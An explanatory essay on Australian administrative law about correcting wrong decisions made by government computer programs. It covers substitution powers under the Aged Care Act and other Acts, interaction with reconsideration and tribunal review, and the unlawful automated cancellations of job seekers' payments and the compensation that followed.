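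The High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v Makasa* (2021) shows why that limit matters. A delegate cancelled Likumbo Makasa's visa on character grounds, the tribunal decided that he should keep it, and the Minister then cancelled it again. The court held that the Minister could not use the power a second time on the same facts, although later events or new information could have justified another cancellation. Without such a limit, the Minister could have defeated the tribunal's decision by repeating the delegate's cancellation.

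Section 33(1) also leaves the effective date uncertain. A fresh decision can correct Leah's payment from April onwards, but the section does not itself authorise an official to backdate the correction to February. Backdating would depend on the Act governing her benefit.

### Reviewing a decision without a request

Some Acts let an agency review its own decisions even if nobody has complained. Section 126 of the Social Security (Administration) Act gives the Secretary this power if there is sufficient reason for a review. Section 142, in AustLII's copy, refers to the Secretary affirming the decision, varying it, or setting it aside and substituting a new one. The Secretary can therefore correct a program's wrong payment without certifying a malfunction or showing a jurisdictional error, which makes up for much of what section 6A lacks.

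Own-initiative review is in some ways better than a substitution power. It covers mistakes by staff as well as by programs, which helps when nobody is sure which caused the error. But section 126 applies only to decisions under social security law. An official working under another Act has to look for an equivalent, which may not cover the same decisions. The Aged Care Act, for example, has a separate section on revoking an incorrect determination of how much a person must contribute to their care.

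| Route | What it can correct | Time limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution power | A program's decision that meets the trigger | 60 days under section 7C; none in the other Acts discussed | The Act must contain the power |
| Treating the decision as no decision | A decision with a jurisdictional error | No fixed limit | A court may disagree about the error |
| Section 33(1) | Possibly a valid decision that is wrong | No fixed limit | The Act may show a contrary intention |
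| Own-initiative review | Decisions that the Act lets the agency review | Depends on the Act | Many decisions may not be covered |

A substitution power is most useful in cases like Leah's, where the decision is valid but based on wrong data. Without this power or a power to review the decision on their own initiative, the official must rely on the uncertain argument from section 33(1) or wait for Leah to ask for a review. A substitution power is less useful where the program's legal error is so serious that its decision has no effect. Even then, it spares the official from predicting whether a court would find a jurisdictional error.

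### Whether a deadline shuts out the other routes

If the Secretary discovers on day 61 that a program wrongly listed a medicine, there is a strong argument that the Secretary cannot use the general power in section 33(1) to correct the listing. Parliament put a deadline on the specific power to replace incorrect decisions, and that deadline would achieve very little if the Secretary could make the same correction under a general power the next day. Courts have long been reluctant to let officials use a general power to escape the conditions on a specific one. In the Toorak land tax case, the High Court similarly refused to read a power to amend assessments as a way around a three-year limit on refunds.

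The opposing argument is that subsection 7C(4) limits only when the Secretary may make a "substituted decision" and does not make the first decision final after 60 days. The Act also gives the Secretary other ways to deal with errors, including the power in section 9D to correct the register, so Parliament cannot have meant section 7C to be the only one. If the program's decision involved a jurisdictional error, there may be no decision for the Secretary to replace or for the deadline to protect. In *Bhardwaj*, the Minister argued unsuccessfully that it would be incongruous for the tribunal to reopen a case after the 28-day limit for going to the Federal Court had expired. However, Justices Gaudron and Gummow accepted that a decision without jurisdictional error would be fully effective once the 28 days had passed.

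The better answer probably depends on the kind of error. If a decision is valid but incorrect, the deadline should rule out section 33(1), because otherwise the company with the 40,000 bottles would gain almost nothing from the deadline. If the decision is unlawful, the deadline should not rule out *Bhardwaj*, since Parliament would need much clearer words to make such a decision binding after two months. Nor should it rule out powers that Parliament has expressly given for another purpose, such as correcting the register, as long as the Secretary meets their conditions.

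The argument for exclusion is weaker where the substitution power has no deadline, as under the Aged Care Act. Subsection 582(6) of that Act also preserves rights to review and reconsideration, and subsection (5B) lets the System Governor keep using the ordinary powers while a program is operating. Neither subsection mentions section 33(1) or decisions with jurisdictional errors. An aged care official will seldom need to rely on section 33(1) or jurisdictional error, because the official can substitute a decision at any time and backdate it to the day of the mistake.

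## How replacement fits with internal and tribunal review

An aged care official can replace a computer program's decision while someone else in the department is reviewing it. The Aged Care Act has only a few lines on what happens then, and the other Acts with substitution powers have even less.

### From the computer to the tribunal

Suppose a program classifies Rose, an older woman, at level 3 for home support when she should be at level 5. Under the Aged Care Act, she has 28 days after the day she is notified to ask the System Governor to reconsider. Her request must be in writing and give reasons. The department must acknowledge it within 14 days. Within 90 days of receiving it, a reviewer must affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside and make a new one, and must explain why.

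If Rose still disagrees, she can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal. She usually has 28 days from an event such as notice of the decision, according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Administrative Review Tribunal*. The tribunal can extend this limit, even after it has passed.

Replacement has no fixed place in this sequence. An official can replace Rose's classification before she complains, while the reviewer is working on it, or long after her 28 days have passed.

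It isn't clear how senior a delegate must be to review a program's decision. The System Governor can reconsider the decision personally or pass it to a delegate who was not involved in it and is at least as senior as the person who made it. The Act treats the program's decision as the System Governor's own, so on a literal reading the delegate would need to be as senior as the System Governor. Parliament can hardly have intended that for routine classifications. It is more sensible to compare the delegate's seniority with that of the staff who would otherwise have made the decision.

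Under some Acts, a decision that the head of an agency makes personally can go straight to the tribunal. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Jurisdiction List* (2025) gives decisions by the chief executive of AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, as an example. Section 541A of the Biosecurity Act, in the Federal Register of Legislation, expressly provides that the Director of Biosecurity does not "personally" make a program's decision for the purposes of the review provisions. This presumably keeps internal review available to importers. According to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Reviewable decisions*, a new decision-maker conducts that review, and the importer has 30 days to apply.

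The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) says agencies should consider whether to stop programs from reviewing other decisions. The Aged Care Act's list of tasks for programs does not include reconsideration, although rules can add to the list. But if the department gives no notice of a result within the 90 days, the Act treats the System Governor as having affirmed the original decision. Rose can then go to the tribunal, where a member may be the first person to consider her classification.

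### A new decision and a new 28 days

A substituted decision in aged care is reviewable if the original was. Rose might miss the deadline for seeking review of the original decision and later learn that an official has raised her to level 4, which is better but still one level too low. She could then seek review of the new decision.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The department notifies Rose that she is at level 3 |
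| 28 | Last day to ask for reconsideration of level 3 |
| 50 | An official substitutes level 4 |
| 64 | Last day for the department to give written notice of level 4 |
| 92 | Last day to ask for reconsideration of level 4, if notice came on day 64 |
| 182 | Last day for the reviewer's answer, if Rose asked on day 92 |
| 210 | Usual last day to apply to the tribunal, if the answer came on day 182 |

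The new 28 days run from the notice, so if the department sends it on day 52, Rose has until day 80. If the department never sends it, the substituted decision is still valid, but her time to challenge it doesn't start. She can ask the reviewer for level 5. If the official did not backdate the change to day 0, she can also ask for an earlier date of effect.

Computer programs used in aged care can allocate places to individuals, decide the order of allocation and work on star ratings for care homes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) names the provisions for all three. None of these decisions is on the Act's list of reviewable decisions, although rules can add them. If a program puts Rose too far down the queue, the substitution power may be the only way under the Act to correct her position. She could not have the substituted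 decision reviewed either, yet section 583 would still require the notice to explain how to apply for reconsideration.

In other Acts, the right to review may depend on which provision the official uses to make the new decision. The tribunal has no general power to review government decisions. Section 12 of the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) makes a decision reviewable if an Act or legislative instrument provides for an application to the tribunal about it. Under section 101B of the National Health Act (AustLII), the official makes the substituted decision "under a provision of this Part", meaning one of the ordinary provisions. Any review that applies to ordinary decisions under that provision should therefore apply to the new one. The note referring readers to Part VIIA is consistent with this, but the right to review has to come from Part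 VIIA itself.

Section 3GC of the Health Insurance Act and section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act simply let the official substitute one action or decision for another. An agency could argue that a right to review ordinary decisions does not apply, because the official used the substitution power instead of the ordinary one. The Aged Care Act gives this argument some support because it lists substituted decisions separately. The better reading is probably that a new decision to refuse a medicine is still a decision about that medicine, and is reviewable if the first one was. Otherwise, an official could remove a company's right to review by replacing one refusal with another.

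### When a review is already under way

Suppose instead that Rose asks for reconsideration on day 20, and an official substitutes level 4 on day 50 without consulting the reviewer. Under subsection 582(6), the power to substitute "does not limit any other provision" of the Act on review or reconsideration, so the substitution does not cancel her request. But the reviewer now has a request about the level 3 decision, which no longer applies if the new decision took effect from day 0.

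The Act has no rule that transfers Rose's request to the new decision. The reviewer could treat the request as about her classification generally, which is what she cares about, and decide whether she should be at level 5. That would be sensible, but the reviewer's power is to affirm, vary or set aside the decision that Rose asked about. If the department just closes the file, the 90 days will run out on day 110 and the Act will treat the System Governor as having affirmed level 3, even though Rose is now at level 4.

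Rose can avoid the problem by making a second request, about level 4, within 28 days of the notice. If level 4 satisfies her, she can withdraw the first request. An official who knows about a pending reconsideration should speak to the reviewer before substituting a decision. It may be simpler to let the reviewer make the correction, especially if Rose disputes more than the official is prepared to change.

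### When the official refuses

The Aged Care Act lists a decision to substitute as reviewable, but not a refusal to substitute. The omission is probably deliberate, because the same list includes refusals to vary or revoke determinations about a person's income, assets and contribution rate. A person cannot seek reconsideration or tribunal review of a refusal to substitute unless rules add it to the list.

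An official who ignores a letter does not make a reviewable decision either. Under section 16 of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act, silence can count as a refusal, but only if a refusal would be reviewable and legislation gives the official a fixed period to act. The substitution power meets neither condition.

The lack of review matters less if Rose can still challenge the computer's decision itself. If an official refuses on day 15 to replace the level 3 decision, she has 13 days left to ask for reconsideration, and the reviewer can consider everything the official rejected. But asking an official to substitute a decision does not pause the 28-day time limit for reconsideration. Someone who waits until day 40 for an answer may lose the right to reconsideration, which is the stronger of the two. Rose can ask for both in the same letter, as long as she gives reasons and pays any fee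 that applies.

After day 28, Rose can ask for more time. She can also ask the System Governor to reconsider the decision under section 561, which requires no formal request, only "sufficient reason". Neither option helps with her place in the queue, because both apply only to reviewable decisions. She may need judicial review for that. The *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* covers administrative decisions made, proposed or required under legislation, whether or not the official had discretion. A refusal to use a statutory power may qualify, but the court would decide only whether the refusal was lawful.

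### After an application to the tribunal

Once somebody applies to the tribunal, the agency generally can no longer replace the decision. Under section 31 of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act, the decision "may not be altered otherwise than by the Tribunal". "Alter" includes setting a decision aside and substituting another. The exceptions are when the parties and the tribunal all consent to the change, or when the tribunal sends the decision back to the agency for reconsideration. Section 26 of the *Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975*, which governed the previous tribunal, also restricted the decision-maker's powers after an application.

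The rule protects applicants from an agency that changes its decision during a case. Leah, whose benefit should have been $350 a week, might ask the tribunal to review the program's decision to pay her $170. Without the rule, the agency could change the amount to $200 the day before the hearing, and she would have prepared her case against a figure that no longer applied.

It can also delay a correction that everybody wants. An application does not suspend the decision, so Leah would keep receiving $170 unless the tribunal ordered otherwise. If the official found her payslips and wanted to pay $350, Leah would have to consent and the tribunal would have to make an order. That should be quick if only the two of them are involved and both are willing, but it might not be if a third person had joined the case, because every party has to consent. Leah might also want to argue for $380, to reflect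 her son's medicine. Section 31 does not specify whether her review would continue against the new figure, so she should settle that before consenting.

The restriction covers only a decision that is before the tribunal. If a fault affects 10,000 people and 12 of them have applied to the tribunal, the agency can replace the remaining 9,988 decisions straight away and seek consent to replace the 12.

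In aged care, the tribunal reviews the reconsideration decision, not the program's original decision, so the System Governor might argue that replacing the program's decision does not alter the one under review. That argument should fail, because it would let the agency change Rose's classification while the tribunal was deciding it. Also, once a person has reconsidered the case, there is probably no computer decision still in force to replace. If nobody answered Rose's request within 90 days, the argument isn't available, because the Act then makes the program's decision the reconsideration decision.

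Another Act can displace section 31 by showing a contrary intention. An ordinary power to replace an incorrect decision probably does not show one, since officials can use it fully before anyone applies for review. Section 495B of the Migration Act is more likely to show one, because it operates despite any other Commonwealth law. The Minister could arguably use it during a tribunal case, and the applicant would have little reason to object, because the new decision must be more favourable.

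### When the faster remedy expires first

A short deadline for substituting a decision can pass before a review shows that substitution was needed. Section 7C, in the Federal Register of Legislation, gives the Secretary 60 days, including the day of the program's decision. If an Act combined this limit with the aged care periods of 28 days to request reconsideration and 90 days to answer, the power to substitute could expire before the reconsideration was finished.

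On day 0, a faulty program wrongly refuses 3,000 applications and notifies everyone the same day. One applicant asks for reconsideration on day 20. The reviewer has until day 110 to decide and discovers the fault on day 85. The reviewer can correct that applicant's decision, but the power to substitute the other 2,999 expired at the end of day 59. If those applicants did not know about the fault, most of them probably also missed their day 28 deadline to ask for reconsideration.

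The agency had a chance to prevent this, because when the request arrived on day 20, an official still had 39 days after that day to substitute decisions. Someone only needed to check whether the complaint pointed to a fault in the program before the reviewer finished the case. Going to the tribunal would not have helped the other applicants either. Section 31 restricts changes to a decision under review, but it does not stop the 60 days from running, even for the person who applied.

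An agency that has missed the deadline for substitution may be able to reconsider the remaining decisions on its own initiative, if the Act allows it. Substitution has no deadline in aged care, so the System Governor would not need to do this to correct a widespread fault.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Under the Aged Care Act | Substitution | Reconsideration | Tribunal review |
|---|---|---|---|
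| Who starts it | The System Governor | An affected person or the System Governor | An affected person |
| Cost to the person | None | Rules may set a fee for classification cases | The tribunal may charge a fee |
| Speed | No deadline, but possibly the same day | 90 days, or longer if the reviewer needs information from the person | As quickly as proper consideration permits |
| Independence | No requirement that the official be uninvolved | The System Governor or an uninvolved delegate | An independent tribunal |
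| Reasons | Section 583 requires notice but not reasons | Required | Required |
| Many identical errors | An official can correct every affected decision | Usually one request at a time | Usually one case at a time |

Substitution is most useful when nobody disputes the mistake. If a clerk entered the wrong income, an official can fix it without a new assessor, a hearing or an exchange of arguments. Substitution is also the only remedy in the table that officials can easily apply to a large group of people who have not complained. The System Governor could start a reconsideration for each of 3,000 people, but would have to notify each of them within 14 days of starting and find uninvolved reviewers. For residential care classifications, the department would also have to arrange 3,000 new assessments.

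Replacing thousands of incorrect decisions still creates work, because each person whose decision was reviewable gets a new right to reconsideration. A rushed correction that replaces one wrong level with another could produce more disputes than the original fault.

Reconsideration is better for a person who has new evidence or disagrees with a judgement. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviewing decisions* gives the example of Margaret, a 78-year-old whom the department has placed in the medium priority category. After several recent falls, she sends updated medical records and a letter from her doctor describing her increased risk of harm without urgent support, and the reviewer changes her priority to high. If a program had made the first decision, it might have been right on the facts at the time, and an official could not call it incorrect just because her health had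 since declined. The reviewer can consider the new information without having to find that the program made a mistake.

The tribunal is the strongest option for a person who thinks the agency is defending a bad decision. Within 28 days of hearing about the application, the decision-maker must normally give the tribunal a statement of reasons and every relevant document it holds. The tribunal can order further detail on the facts and evidence. When a computer made the decision, an official has to write the statement afterwards, but the documents may include records of what the program did. The agency must normally give the applicant copies. Someone who asks for substitution has no similar right under section 583.

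The tribunal can also issue guidance decisions, which its members must have regard to in later cases. These may help the next person with the same problem, but they do not correct decisions about people who never applied to the tribunal.

None of the three remedies guarantees Rose a result at least as good as the original decision. A reviewer or the tribunal could find that she belongs at level 2. She has more warning of that in a reconsideration than in a substitution, because the reviewer must have due regard to procedural fairness. She can also withdraw her request for reconsideration before the reviewer decides.

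### A tribunal has to apply the same rule

An independent tribunal can change the result of an official's decision but not the legislation that determines it, though people often expect the tribunal to have more freedom than the official who turned them down. Donnelly (2024), in the *University of Tasmania Law Review*, describes the tribunal as part of an "administrative continuum", in which it considers a case afresh as one stage of government decision-making. It can exercise the decision-maker's powers for that purpose. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, the tribunal can affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside and either make a new one or send the matter back.

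The tribunal's members might be more sympathetic than the official, but they would have to apply the same formula to the week when Leah's employer paid her twice, and they would reach the same $220.

The tribunal has more freedom when the law gives the decision-maker a choice. If the agency had properly considered Leah's medical costs and settled on $365, the tribunal could still choose $380 without finding a mistake in the first figure. It could also take a different view of the facts, for example by accepting evidence of Leah's income that the agency had rejected.

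The tribunal's power therefore depends largely on how the legislation describes the computer's task. If the law requires the decision-maker to assess what care Rose needs, and the department uses a formula only as an aid, the tribunal can depart from the formula. If the law requires her level to be the formula's result, the tribunal can correct an assessor's answer used in the formula, such as whether Rose can shower alone. It cannot raise her level on the ground that the formula gives that answer too little weight.

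## How wrong decisions are found and how often they are replaced

An official might be able to move Rose from level 3 to level 5 in an afternoon, but won't do so if nobody knows that level 3 is wrong. The substitution powers don't provide a way to alert officials to wrong decisions. The Department of Health tells the public that the System Governor's ability to override a program "helps protect against any issues in the automated process", but the strength of that protection depends on how the department finds the issues.

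### Ways of noticing a mistake

Complaints are the cheapest source of information, and they work best for errors the affected person can see. Leah knows what she earns, so she would notice if a letter gave her income as $620. Rose may feel that level 3 is too low, but she can't tell whether the program lost an answer or the rules produce that result. People also have little reason to complain about errors in their favour, so an agency that relies on complaints will hear mostly about underpayments.

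The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* guide of March 2025, prepared with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department, advises agencies to monitor complaints data and to decide early what their complaints systems should record. This is useful because 40 complaints about low classifications may look like separate disagreements until someone notices that they all followed the same software update.

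Sampling can find wrong decisions that nobody has complained about. Staff choose decisions at random, work out the right answer from the original documents and compare it with the program's. This also gives the agency an estimate of its error rate. But a modest sample will usually miss a rare fault. One fault in the employment department's compliance system affected 88 job seekers over almost six years. The caseload was roughly 700,000 in May 2025, and a random sample of 400 people from a caseload of that size would have had about a 95% chance of missing all 88.

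Testing can find rare faults if somebody thinks of the right case. The Ombudsman recommends tests with known outcomes, in which staff invent a person, work out the correct decision and check that the program produces it. The policy area should lead these tests, and staff should repeat them whenever the system changes. Staff should work from the legislation, because a test based on the agency's summary of the rules will repeat any mistake in the summary.

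The Ombudsman wants each decision point recorded and linked to the relevant law, in a form that users can't alter, so that auditors can trace a result. Frontline staff may notice odd results sooner than an auditor, but they need somewhere to report them and a colleague with authority to act. Agencies can also have experienced officers decide the same files as the program and compare the results. Any differences show where to look for errors, although the officers may have made them.

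None of this is compulsory. The guide's checklist is advice, and an agency can lawfully run a program without following all of it.

### When "must" became "may"

The cancellation of job seekers' payments is the best-documented Australian test of these methods. Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required a decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet mutual obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected a person's excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

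The computer system kept working as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explained in August 2025 that an officer at Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments, first decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the system immediately cancelled the payment. It did not allow for the new discretion, and the officers did not exercise it themselves. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

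With each cancellation, the person lost four weeks of income support and had to apply again to restart their payments. The employment department's page on *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* reports 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Some of the 964 people affected therefore lost their payments more than once.

Many of them were badly placed to complain. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only 16% of people using the main employment service over much of the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or very limited literacy. The Ombudsman also found that Services Australia did not explain penalty decisions well enough in its letters. Even a confident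 reader would have struggled to tell from such a letter that an officer had skipped a step the law had only recently introduced.

### Why the checks missed it

The employment department believed that the amendment would support its existing practice and that nothing needed to change. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording.

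Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and told the department that a meeting was "critically important". After the two agencies met, the department wrote that the bill was not intended to change existing processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again.

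The same belief weakened most of the later checks. Before each software release, the department tested its code against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from, but nobody had updated those rules for the new discretion. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they thought it supported these cancellations. Comparing the program's decisions with human ones would not have revealed the error, because the officers were making the same mistake. A random sample would have contained many unlawful cancellations, but a checker applying the old rule would have approved them.

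The department's outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. By then, the system had been cancelling payments unlawfully for about 17 months. A check that started with the wording of the section could have found the error in the first week.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also sets out how the department found several other faults in the same compliance system.

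| Fault | How it came to light | How long it had existed | Job seekers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stayed in the penalty zone too long | The department's IT area identified it in April 2020 | Since July 2018 | 1,165, including the next fault |
| A second fault with the same effect | The department identified it in June 2021 | After policy changes in December 2020 | Included above |
| People stayed in the penalty zone after a demerit had been removed | Regular assurance work in February 2024 | Since the repair of the first two faults | 73 |
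| People entered the penalty zone before an assessment was complete | Compliance and IT staff compared the business rules with the system in May 2024 | Since July 2018 | 88 |
| The system cancelled payments without considering the discretion | Outside lawyers raised it in September 2023 | Since April 2022 | 964 |

Internal checks found four of the five faults. They were better at finding where the system didn't do what the department intended than at finding where the department's intention was inconsistent with the law. They could also be slow, since one fault lasted from the day the scheme began until May 2024. The department took more than two years to release a fix for the first fault after its IT area identified it, and the repairs then caused the third fault.

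The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole system in 2025 and concluded that nobody could give assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of its decisions. Deloitte later had to correct some footnotes and references in its report, according to the employment department's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. The department accepted the main findings and kept working on the recommendations.

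### From a warning to a pause

The cancellations continued for almost ten months after the lawyers' warning. The department took nearly six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The advice was not final until September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought the department knew enough to act once it had the draft. By continuing, the department left job seekers to bear the consequences if the draft was right.

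An official with a substitution power could face the same delay, because they might reasonably want firm legal advice before replacing past decisions. But an agency doesn't need that advice before it stops a program from making new decisions. If the agency pauses a lawful program by mistake, it can usually make the delayed decisions later, whereas people living on income support cannot so easily recover from four weeks without payments.

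After the Secretary decided to pause cancellations, another 45 job seekers automatically lost their payments under a different provision, section 42AM. Agencies therefore need to check that a program has actually stopped.

Someone who lost a payment in April 2022 could have waited more than three years for a letter about the mistake. In a November 2024 data release, the department mentioned possible errors, but it did not begin contacting the affected people about compensation until 5 June 2025. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning at least one job seeker that another failure might lead to a cancellation, although those cancellations had stopped seven months earlier.

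### Compensation without a replacement decision

Section 6A gives no power to substitute a decision. The Secretary could review decisions under section 126 and might have been able to set aside an old cancellation, but the person affected still would not have received the missing money. *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' instructions for reviewing officers, explains that social security law offered "no practical remedy" because of its limits on arrears. The department instead used the Commonwealth's compensation scheme for defective administration.

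Reviewing officers had to decide whether an officer who considered the discretion properly would probably have left the payment in place. They looked at matters such as housing, illness, family violence and caring responsibilities, including information nobody had considered at the time. If so, the person received four weeks of payments at their previous rate, and if not, the department invited them to send more information. Everyone could also make a separate claim for further losses, such as default fees on a loan.

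By 1 December 2025 the department had made 651 recommendations for immediate compensation, totalling $936,124.80, or about $1,438 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that month that Services Australia had paid $872,963.80 to 604 people. Of the roughly 300 people who received no such recommendation, only 54 had sent additional information.

The Ombudsman did not consider this process fair or reasonable. The agencies had made the error, but people who missed out had to find evidence about events up to three years old. The department's first letter didn't tell them when the cancellation had happened or why. About five in six of these people had sent nothing further, even though the department had invited them to, which also suggests that agencies should not rely on complaints to find errors.

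A substitution power like the one in aged care might have helped by letting officials backdate a new decision to the day of the cancellation. It would not necessarily have overridden the limits on arrears, and it would probably have helped only the people whose payments an officer would have left in place. But if *Bhardwaj* applied to these cancellations, all 964 people could have argued for their missing payments.

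The number of people with a possible claim has grown since the first investigation. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has identified 8,659 potentially invalid cancellations since April 2022 for "unemployment failures", such as losing a job through misconduct, involving 8,546 people. There were many more cancellations under section 42AM, which applies to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cited an analysis in the *Guardian* that put the number of people unlawfully affected at more than 300,000.

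The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has argued that many of those people may have lost nothing, because a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. Some had presumably stopped needing the payment. But others may have struggled to pay their rent before they found work, so the figure doesn't show how many suffered a loss.

In October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations began using its own data to identify people who may be owed money and to invite them, in batches, to apply. Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October, while those under section 42AF(2) remained paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, said he expected the paused cancellations to resume in early 2027, with people involved in key parts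 of the process.

### What is known about the number of substitutions

Of the Acts compared earlier, only the Aged Care Act has provisions on computer decisions that require a public count of substituted decisions. Under subsection 583(7), the health department's annual report must include the total number and kinds of substituted actions, and describe the kinds of computer action that the System Governor was satisfied were not correct.

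The first count should cover the eight months from the Act's commencement in November 2025 to June 2026. Commonwealth agencies publish their annual performance results in October, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026), so the count was due in October 2026. It is unclear whether the department has published it.

The figure should include decisions replaced outside the health department. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists separate arrangements for aged care programs at Services Australia and the Department of Veterans' Affairs, both of which act for the System Governor. If a Services Australia officer replaces an incorrect decision about a person's contributions to their care, the health department has to learn of it, or the published number will be too low.

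No official count is readily available of how often officials use their powers over doctors' placements, subsidised medicines, therapeutic goods, biosecurity or visas. An agency may have given a number to a Senate committee or released one under freedom of information law, so the lack of a well-known figure does not prove that officials never use these powers. The public would have no way of knowing if Medicare had corrected a single entry, such as the Dubbo doctor's.

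The compensation figures show how many people received money after unlawful cancellations. No official used a substitution power to help these people, so the figures do not show how often such powers are used.

### What 50 substitutions would mean

The number of decisions that officials replace does not show how many were wrong. If an agency reports that its program made 200,000 decisions in a year and that officials replaced 50 of them, the program might have made only 50 mistakes, all of which staff found, or it might have made 2,000, of which staff found one in 40.

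| | Accurate program | Less accurate program |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 (0.025%) | 2,000 (1%) |
| Wrong decisions found and replaced | 50 (100%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Wrong decisions left in place | 0 | 1,950 |
| Chance that a random sample of 400 contains no errors | About 90% | About 2% |

The published figure would be 50 in both cases. A higher figure would also be hard to interpret, because an agency that replaced 1,500 decisions might have a worse program than another agency or might be looking harder for errors. If ministers and journalists treated every replacement as an embarrassment, staff would have a reason to look less.

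The last row of the table shows the easiest way to tell the two programs apart. The agency could check a random sample of 400 of a program's original decisions. If four were wrong, the error rate would almost certainly be much higher than 0.025%. If none were wrong, a 1% error rate would be very unlikely, but a 0.2% rate would still be quite possible, because at that rate a sample of 400 has about a 45% chance of containing no wrong decisions. For a sample of 1,500, the chance is about 5%.

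A larger sample could also show how well the agency's complaints process and routine checks find mistakes. With a 1% error rate, 4,000 randomly chosen decisions should contain about 40 errors. If officials had replaced only one of those 40 before sampling began, complaints and routine checks would be finding roughly 2.5% of mistakes. This estimate depends on the reviewers being right about the law. The people who checked job seekers' cancellations against the old rule, for example, would have reported an error rate close to zero.

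Separate figures for each kind of decision would help to explain the total, and could reveal a program that handles priority categories well but often gets classifications wrong. It would also help to know whether staff or the affected person found each mistake, how many people asked for a replacement and were refused, and how many won a reconsideration or tribunal case. The date of each original decision matters too, because a correction made in August may concern a decision from the previous financial year, and dividing one year's corrections by the same year's decisions can then mislead.

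Subsection 583(7) requires none of these additional figures, not even the number of decisions the programs made. If an official found 500 actions incorrect and replaced only 50, the annual report would have to describe the kinds of action among the 500 but would not have to give their number. Subsection 583(8) lets the System Governor publish more information if it is not personal information, so the department could publish the missing numbers without a change to the Act.

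Some of the relevant data is already available in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026), which includes the number of aged care assessments completed each quarter. This number is only a rough guide to how many decisions the programs make, because one assessment can lead to both a classification and a priority category, and the department notes that assessors still make some classification decisions themselves.

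Even a complete count of incorrect decisions would leave out people who complain that the rules themselves are unfair, as in the dispute over home support funding. Parliament has required an independent review of the Aged Care Act, which would be an opportunity to ask for better figures. The review must begin within six months after November 2028 and must consider the quality and timeliness of published data about the system.

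### How often people change a result when they look at it

Most research on how often officials depart from automated results concerns advice given before a decision. A program suggests a risk score or a level of support, and an official reviewing the file chooses whether to follow the suggestion. This is similar to an assessor override. Researchers can calculate how often officials depart from the suggestions because the officials see all of them, including those that raise no concern.

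That rate is a poor guide to how often officials substitute decisions. Officials with a substitution power usually see only the decisions that someone brings to them, and those decisions already have legal effect. An officer who would readily change a suggestion on a screen might hesitate to reopen a six-week-old decision that a family has been relying on. But a decision that reaches an official because of a detailed complaint is more likely to be wrong than one chosen at random. Either difference could make the two rates diverge, so Rose could not use a study showing that assessors reject one suggestion in ten to estimate how likely an official is to replace her classification.

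The review of job seekers' cancellations provides a rare figure for decisions that had already taken effect. Officers who considered the cases individually recommended immediate compensation in about two thirds of them. But the penalties came from a process already known to be defective, and the officers were deciding whether to use a discretion that nobody had exercised before. The proportion would presumably be much lower for a program that applies a clear formula to accurate data.

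Routine checks can also change many decisions first made by people rather than computers. Private employment service providers decide whether job seekers have met many of their obligations. Before a job seeker can enter the penalty zone, Services Australia must assess whether they are capable of meeting those obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agency judged large numbers of people incapable and returned them to the start of the scheme. The assessment took place whether or not they complained, so they did not need to know that the provider had made a mistake.

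## The aged care funding algorithm in Australia, 2025 to 2026

Support at Home, an Australian government program that pays for older people's care at home, began on 1 November 2025. It covers services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering, and the amount a person receives depends on their classification level. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A rule-based algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing support, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category, which affects how long they wait.

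An assessor who thought the level was wrong could not change it. The System Governor could, at least in law, because section 582(4) of the Aged Care Act lets that office replace a program's action that is "not correct". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Automating administrative processes*, part of a public guide to the Act, states that the System Governor can always do this. The following year's dispute was mainly about letting assessors override the level, and few of those involved seem to have asked what the System Governor could already do.

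### How the tool reaches a level

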